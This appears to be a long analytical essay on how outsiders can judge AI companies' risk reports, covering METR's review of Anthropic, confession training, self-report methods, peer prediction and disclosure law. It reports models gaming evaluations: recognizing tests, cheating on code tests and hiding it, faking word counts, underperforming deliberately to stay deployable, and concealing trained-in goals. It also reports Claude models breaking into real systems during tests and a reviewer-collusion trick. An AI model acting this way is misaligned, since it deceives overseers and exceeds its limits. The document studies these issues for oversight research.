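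The redactions left in the most embarrassing point for Anthropic, METR's view that the company might already have crossed its own threshold, so it is less likely that the company was simply removing bad news. It is harder to tell how much the hidden evidence contributed. METR's plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 is not much narrower than the range of 1.1 to 2.9 from the public index alone. The hidden evidence may therefore have mattered more for METR's view of what was causing the acceleration than for its estimate of the speed.

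### When a company relies on its model

A reviewer who works from a company's report also depends on whatever the company relied on, and for misalignment that includes the behavior of the model itself. In the August report, Anthropic gives four arguments for believing that its models do not have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that nobody has noticed:

- Its experience with earlier models makes this unlikely.
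- Its experiments with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment make it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular way it trained these models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- Its tests of the models' alignment make it unlikely.

The company concludes from these four arguments that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they can fail separately. If the four were independent and each divided the odds of misalignment by 3, together they would divide the odds by 81, but if they all depended on the same kind of test, the total would be little more than 3. The actual figure is presumably somewhere in between, because what Anthropic knows about its earlier models must come partly from similar tests, while its knowledge of how it trained the current ones does not depend on how they behave when someone is watching.

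Evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which the company lists as a limitation of its case. If so, its report may repeat a false impression that a model gave it. An evaluator therefore has to discount the report both for the chance that the model fooled the company and for the chance that the company misdescribed what it found.

A hypothetical case shows how the two interact. Suppose that a safe model passes a company's alignment tests 95% of the time. A misaligned one passes 30% of the time, because it sometimes recognizes the tests. The company always reports "low risk" after a pass, and also does so after 10% of failures. A safe model then leads to a report of "low risk" 95.5% of the time and a misaligned one 37% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. The table shows how this ratio changes if the company becomes perfectly honest or the tests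 become harder to fool:

| | Company reports "low risk" after 10% of failures | Company never does this |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models pass 30% of the time | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Misaligned models pass 5% of the time | 6.6 | 19 |

In this example, making the company perfectly honest hardly helps while the tests are easy to fool, so outside reviewers who check only whether the company described its results accurately address the smaller of the two problems. Better tests help more, but their full benefit also requires an honest company.

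The example assumes that the company is equally likely to hide a failure however good its tests are. In practice, hiding failures and missing them may be linked. Pressure to release a model can lead a company to describe its results favorably, and can also make the results less reliable, because the company has less reason to look for signs that the model recognized its tests. An evaluator who estimated the two errors separately would then be too confident.

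### Claude reviews its own maker

The August report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew, or redacted too much. The review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure of the model's own conflict of interest.

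The model reviewer had better access in one respect than the people from METR who reviewed the same section in October. They had only the report, while the model could compare the draft with what employees had written to each other. If it found a sentence in the draft that contradicted an internal document, a human could look up both, so the finding would be valuable no matter who made it.

The model's approval is worth much less than an independent reviewer's. Suppose that a misaligned model has a 30% chance of passing the alignment tests, and that a reviewer has a 30% chance of missing the problem. If the reviewer is independent, the chance that both the tests and the reviewer miss it is 9%. But if the reviewer is the same model, whatever led it to behave well in the tests could also lead it to write a reassuring review, and the chance could be as high as 30%. The review would then add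 nothing when the model is misaligned, which is when a second opinion matters most. Disclosing the model's conflict of interest would warn readers about this problem but wouldn't fix it.

Relying on AI can make a company's report wrong without any deceit, as happened with Anthropic's account of its security incidents in 2026. In July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had used an AI agent to find them by searching about 141,000 test records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company noticed in August, while gathering material for METR, that the search had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth incident.

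So METR's involvement led to a discovery before METR had reviewed anything, because someone had to collect the evidence. This benefit of outside review is probably common, and it is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any reviewer's verdict.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then examined. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but there were only four. A search that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time, and any remaining incidents might be harder to spot than the known ones. Here too, the company's statement about its models relies partly on a report from one of them.

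METR is not fully independent of Anthropic either. Anthropic gave it free tokens for the November assessment, which METR used mostly for data analysis. If an Anthropic model did that analysis, the company's own product helped produce the outside opinion of the company. The risk is small when the model fits a trend to benchmark scores that people can recalculate, but it would be larger if reviewers asked the model to judge which of its own actions looked suspicious.

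### Who pays and who chooses

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors misreported pollution when factories chose and paid them. METR avoids the payment half of this problem. It runs on donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies, according to its website. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could survive without any one company's goodwill.

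But METR needs developers' goodwill to do its work. Several developers have given it access and what it calls "significant free tokens", and only they can provide access to unreleased models and internal documents. The threat of losing that access could influence an evaluator as much as the threat of losing a fee. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas factories in the reformed Gujarat system had to accept the auditor that researchers assigned.

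On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced better terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team's six members have company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk staff, and that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

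Anthropic says it invites evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see this material and give the public reasoned conclusions. The company says they should have relevant expertise and not hold its shares or depend on it. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Having several evaluators would be particularly useful if two of them examined the same question separately, as the engineering colleges did when they repeated the Gujarat auditors' measurements. If each evaluator takes a different subject, nobody will check their findings.

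Anthropic had already joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge makes it harder for a signatory to refuse all outside review. But a partnership could be with METR on the October terms or with a friendly consultant who reads a summary. An evaluator can't tell much from the pledge without knowing who selected the auditor and what the auditor was free to see and publish.

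### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. The article appeared in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators such as METR in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks.

The charge about independence rests on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated the people under audit, would have to step aside. Accounting rules are stricter for good reason, since people can find it hard to accuse a friend of carelessness even when no money is involved. But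 few people understand how to test the most advanced models, and many of them know each other. Excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company could leave reviewers who are independent but unable to recognize a bad argument.

METR's later reviews provide some evidence about how much its ties affect its judgment. They revealed that Anthropic's private report was less certain than its public one, which a reviewer trying to protect the company would be unlikely to disclose. But the reviews don't show that METR was as harsh as a reviewer without ties would have been, and no such reviewer has examined the same material.

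Staffing is also a fair concern, because a team of six can't read everything a large company produces and has to rely on employees to tell it where to look. The November investigation of a single question took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, and it still produced a wide range of estimates.

The complaint that reviewers lack authority is the hardest to answer. Gyges points out that any power METR has over Anthropic exists at Anthropic's discretion. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't end their visits because it dislikes their findings. METR can embarrass Anthropic by announcing that it has lost access, which is a deterrent for a company that has advertised the arrangement. But the deterrent weakens as the company has more to hide. If METR were about to discover something that could stop a major product, ending the arrangement with a vague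 explanation might hurt the company less than letting it continue.

Gyges goes further and suggests that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The facts also fit a simpler motive, which is that Anthropic wanted outside scrutiny without giving an outsider power over it. Whichever motive is right, the arrangement is weaker than bank supervision.

### Reviewers have interests too

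METR's stated mission includes helping the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, and it warns on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems. Donors who share this concern pay for its work. An alarming finding would probably attract more attention and money than a reassuring one, so METR's warnings deserve some discounting, as does its agreement with the claims of a company that controls its access.

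These two interests pull in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out exactly, so it helps to compare a finding with what the reviewer expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate of about 2 times is somewhat more credible because it contradicted its own staff's expectations.

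The same caution applies when evaluators argue for more evaluation. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), an essay published in September, mainly argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because their claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. It says companies and outside investigators should first produce and publish far more concrete evidence. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, though she wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Her proposal would mean more access, work and influence for METR, so her endorsement alone shouldn't persuade anyone that the world needs more METR reports.

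Readers can judge her reasons for publishing evidence without trusting her. Publication would let competitors copy safety methods that work, since legal and social barriers make it hard for companies to share details privately. It would also let scientists outside the industry form their own views. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company employees from faster progress. Publication would also let the public judge the evaluators and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

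That last reason is inconvenient for METR, because acting on it would expose METR's own mistakes. Cotra concedes that METR fell short of the standard in its earlier investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, where it published its methodology but not its prompts or code. Six weeks after her essay, METR published the Anthropic assessment with most of its best evidence missing. By her standard, readers of that assessment can't properly judge whether METR did a good job, and METR has admitted this.

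Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment either. After reading the public version, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She reports that the company's own position had moved from "not yet" in August to "may imminently meet" the threshold in its stock market filing. METR's investigation may have influenced that change, but faster progress between July and November could also explain it. The filing was also written for a different audience, investors, who may welcome such news.

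Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see the full version. Anthropic couldn't withhold material from a subpoena just because publishing it would be inconvenient. Legislators would still need someone with METR's expertise to explain the material.

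## Can honest reporting be made to pay?

Discounting corrects for a party's incentive to report favorably. An evaluator who controls rewards or penalties can sometimes change that incentive instead. This helps only if the party knows something it isn't reporting, which is often true of AI agents that cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents from five models cheated on programming tasks. In 97% of them, the agent recognized in its written reasoning that passing the test conflicted with the task's specification. The agents told the user at least part of the truth in 55% of the episodes, and in 34% they recognized the conflict but did not disclose it.

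### A separate reward for confessing

A model that admits to taking a shortcut in its answer may get a lower score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this penalty. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a second output, called a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the answer's score. A model that cheated can therefore keep the points it gained by cheating and get more for admitting it.

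In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

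It is less clear that the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and an analysis of its errors at that stage found no deliberate omissions. The training may mainly have made its confessions more thorough. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a somewhat improved version, found that the trained model was more likely to describe its misbehavior as a failure to follow instructions. Results seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but left out the reason, which was that a score above 50% would have stopped its developer from deploying it.

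Asking for a separate report without rewarding honesty may achieve little. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which a database query had never returned its results. The user then asked a question that only those results could answer, and the model had to both answer it and fill in a record with a section for unresolved matters. In the second of two runs, 30 records mentioned the missing results, but so did all 30 accompanying answers, so the record never made up for an omission in the answer. The model could recognize the problem, because it answered yes for all 110 logs in an earlier check that asked directly whether any results were missing. Rocchia had created the record's format for another tool, so this disappointing result is an admission against interest.

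### Is the confession written for its grader?

A grader also scores the confession, so training could teach the model to say whatever scores well instead of telling the truth. Barak and colleagues accept that a model can fool the confession grader, but they expect honesty to be the easiest way to get a high score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. A false denial might also fool the confession grader half the time. But a model that cheated can point to the exact line of code that tricks the tests. If the grader accepts such admissions more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than denying.

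OpenAI tested this with a weak grader that was bad at counting words and scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the grader with false word counts, so the grader missed more and more violations in the answers. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. This supports the argument, but OpenAI did not repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement the reward caused.

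The argument is weaker for subtle misconduct. A grader can check an admission by looking at the evidence the model points to, but it has to search the whole answer for faults to check a claim of innocence. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of true admissions, because it sometimes can't follow the evidence, and 90% of false claims of innocence. Training would then favor the false claims. Confessions are therefore likely to work best for blatant cheating, which is also the easiest kind to catch by other means.

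OpenAI's grader seemed to score longer confessions higher, which could encourage a model to list many trivial faults and make the serious ones harder to find. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model might report a problem honestly when asked about it but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

### Teaching models to disclose hidden goals

A model may also be told to hide a goal it has. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit trivial errors would make it disclose such a goal. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 high-school-level questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

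The researchers next gave the model long tasks with a second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. They told the model to keep this goal confidential and questioned it afterward. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. The trained version almost always admitted to having one, and when it had none, it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Depending on the task, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details.

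The training worked much less well when the model learned to admit false answers that the researchers had written for it but did not also learn to give such answers itself. So training it to admit mistakes is not enough unless it would make those mistakes itself.

Disobedience may explain part of the improvement. The training reduced how often the model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, from 72% to 61%, so it may also have made the model less likely to obey the order to keep the goal secret. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because the model still pursued its hidden goals about as often as before. The goals in this test were written in the model's instructions, whereas a model might be unable to describe a goal it had picked up in training.

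Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, addressed that harder case. They implanted known habits in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a single small add-on that made each copy describe its own habit. They tested the add-on on 56 other models, each trained to have a worrying habit and to deny it. An AI investigator identified the habit 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

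The add-on was better at revealing a model's habits than the goal behind them. One model had learned to exploit 52 known biases in the software that scored its answers. It admitted to 16 of these habits with the add-on and 2 without. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores, the goal behind all of these habits.

The add-on can also produce confident false reports. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested it on seven models with hidden habits. Its reports were correct 100% of the time for some models and 0% for others. When it failed completely, more than 95% of its reports described habits the model did not have. The paper's own method, which trains a new add-on for each model, detected all seven habits and roughly halved the rate of false reports. But it requires the data that gave the model its habit, which an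 outside evaluator usually can't get.

### Rewarding answers that someone has checked

When graders can compare a self-report with what the model did, they don't have to rely on their impression of the report. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training based on such comparisons. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does as an assistant. They checked many of the observer's predictions against samples of the assistant's behavior. Both roles use the same weights, but the observer's training rewards only accuracy.

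The researchers tested the observer on new tasks, including ones that involved sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on code. The score below is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen case of misconduct as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| The trained observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
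| An outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| The untrained assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models with the same training as the observer | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The low scores of the two larger models suggest that the observer benefits from access to the assistant's own processing, not just from its training examples. Blandfort and Pawar found little sign of such an advantage when models forecast their own habits. But the observer mostly had to report something the assistant had just done, which is probably easier. The study covered one model, and its test of cheating on code had only 40 cases. When the observer had to reason first and then state a probability, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as a large outside model's.

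The researchers advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. The promise that honesty carries no penalty has limits, because a developer that learns of a fault from a confession or an observer will want to remove it. Training against the model's reports could teach it to stop reporting. The developer can more safely use the report to find and fix the cause, such as a flawed test that rewards cheating.

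### A machine that seems to detect lies

People may also answer more honestly if they expect a lie to fail. In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a technique called the bogus pipeline. Researchers attach a participant to an impressive machine and claim that it measures true attitudes through tiny muscle movements. To make this convincing, the machine correctly "detects" the participant's earlier answers, which the researchers secretly obtained. The participant then predicts what the machine will show for new questions, such as ones about racial prejudice. Someone who believes the machine works has little reason to give a flattering answer, since it would only make them look dishonest as well.

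Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed 31 studies of the technique in 1993 and concluded that it reduces socially desirable answers. It changes what people expect to gain from distorting the truth, even though the machine detects nothing.

A researcher could similarly tell a language model that a detector was reading its activations, but the model might not believe it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and that developers control much of what those systems see. A model would have the same reasons to doubt a promise not to penalize it for confessing. Each bluff that ends up in training data could make later promises less believable, including true ones.

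A real lie detector doesn't depend on a bluff, but training a model against the detector can backfire. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that such training can make models either more honest or better at evading the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a high share of lies, the training kept the model close to its original behavior, and the model was trained on answers collected in advance rather than on its own latest attempts. Catching a high share of lies may be hard. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that detectors trained on some kinds of lie barely outperformed simple prompts on other kinds.

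### Rewarding reports for how they relate to others

Peer prediction rewards a party according to how its report relates to other parties' reports about the same thing, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the truth. Rewarding agreement alone would not work, because everyone could give the same reassuring answer every time. One solution is to subtract the agreement expected between reports about different things.

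For example, two reviewers read the same transcripts of an AI agent's work, half of which contain cheating. Each reviewer judges 90% of them correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Their score is how often they agree about the same transcript minus how often their verdicts match on different transcripts:

| What the reviewers do | Agreement on the same transcript | Agreement on different transcripts | Score |
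|---|---|---|---|
| Both report what they find | 82% | 50% | 32 points |
| One reports honestly, the other always says "no cheating" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always say "no cheating" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both say "cheating" if the word count is even | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

A reviewer who always gives reassurance scores zero, and a reviewer whose partner is honest does best by being honest too. The last row shows how collusion breaks the scheme. If half the transcripts have an even number of words, the reviewers can score higher by agreeing to base their reports on whether the word count is even than by looking for cheating.

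Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, applied the idea to AI systems. They asked a language model whether two responses were based on the same source, such as a document that two systems had summarized, instead of asking which response was better. Distorting a summary tends to remove information about the source, which makes the match harder to recognize. When the researchers altered responses to mislead the evaluator, this method scored 0.70 to 0.77 at distinguishing faithful from problematic responses, where 0.5 is guessing. Ordinary AI judges scored 0.54 to 0.67.

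Robertson and Koyejo's guarantee assumes that each system only transforms its own information and shares no source of randomness with the others. They acknowledge that it can fail if systems add irrelevant content that they have in common. Two copies of one model could do this without communicating, since they have the same tendencies. Reviewers built by different developers would be safer, though they may have been trained on much of the same text. The method is even harder to apply to a company's statements about its own unreleased model, because there may be no independent information from anyone else to compare them with.

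### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

In 1994 the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analyzed how a regulator can encourage offenders to report themselves without making offenses more attractive. Suppose a regulator has a 10% chance of discovering a violation and fines the company $1 million if it does. Staying silent costs the company $100,000 on average. If the fine for a company that reports itself is $95,000, reporting is cheaper. A violation still costs almost as much as before, so deterrence hardly weakens, and the regulator saves the expense of an investigation.

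Confession training lets the model keep its entire gain from cheating and also rewards it for admitting that it cheated. This can reveal cheating but doesn't discourage it.

Leniency works less well when outsiders are unlikely to discover a violation. If the chance of discovery were 1% instead of 10%, the fine for self-reporting would have to be under $10,000. A company that reports may also lose customers or face lawsuits. If those losses totaled $500,000, even waiving the fine would not make reporting worthwhile. AI companies often face both problems, because few outsiders can see their internal systems and an admission can become international news.

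The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives some penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. In 2011, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies improved their compliance and environmental performance after reporting their own violations and committing to police their own conduct. But these companies had volunteered, so they may have been more willing to improve from the start.

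### What the law requires AI companies to report

California's SB 53 makes some false reassurances illegal. A developer of the most powerful models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about their catastrophic risks or how it manages them, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers. That is little for a company that has just raised more than $81 billion, so the publicity from a lawsuit may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

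Companies write their own frameworks, which can make violations hard to prove. In February 2026 the campaign group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined strong hacking ability with the ability to act autonomously for long periods. The accusation would have been harder to make if OpenAI's framework had been vaguer.

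SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to undermine its developer's controls, it occurs outside a test meant to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The disabled filter that Anthropic disclosed in August would probably not have qualified, since the company found no evidence of misuse.

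The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine a provider for breaching this duty, or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, which could affect a decision that a $1 million penalty would not.

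Investors can also sue a company listed in the United States for misleading them. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, prohibits untrue statements of important facts and omissions that make other statements misleading. Investors who sue under it have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. They generally don't have to prove intent if they sue over the filing that a company makes before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's stock market launch therefore gave investors a legal way to challenge what it had told them about its risks.

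A rating such as "low risk" is an opinion, which makes it harder to challenge than a statement of fact. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A company might be vulnerable to that argument if it published a confident rating while its internal assessment was much less certain.

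The Securities and Exchange Commission has already acted on false claims about what AI products can do. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, a formerly listed restaurant technology company, had made misleading statements about its AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but most orders required human help. The commission ordered the company to stop violating the law but did not fine it. Such claims are easier to disprove than claims that the risk of catastrophe is low, because investigators can count the orders that needed human help.

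### When liability makes companies say less

A company can avoid liability for false statements by making fewer statements. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that silence violates the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A lawyer might therefore advise an AI company to delete a detailed risk estimate that no law requires it to publish.

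Liability can leave an evaluator better informed even if fewer companies say they are safe. In the earlier example, 98% of safe companies and 90% of unsafe ones said they were safe, so the statement raised an evaluator's confidence that a company was safe only from 70% to 72%. If liability reduced those shares to 80% and 40%, the same statement would raise the evaluator's confidence from 70% to about 82%, and silence would lower it to about 44%. The evaluator would learn more because liability would deter more than half of the false claims but less than a fifth of the true ones.

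If only precise claims carry a legal risk, companies, including honest ones, may replace them with claims too vague to disprove. Evaluators would then lose the statements that were easiest to check.

A duty to report reduces this problem because a company can also be penalized for staying silent. Confidentiality can help too. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so a company can inform the authorities without giving the same details to competitors and lawyers. But the public then learns less and has to trust the authorities to act on the reports.

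But a duty to report what a company discovers can also discourage it from looking. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that keeps poor logs may never have anything to report. So an evaluator would also need to require monitoring and check whether companies do it.
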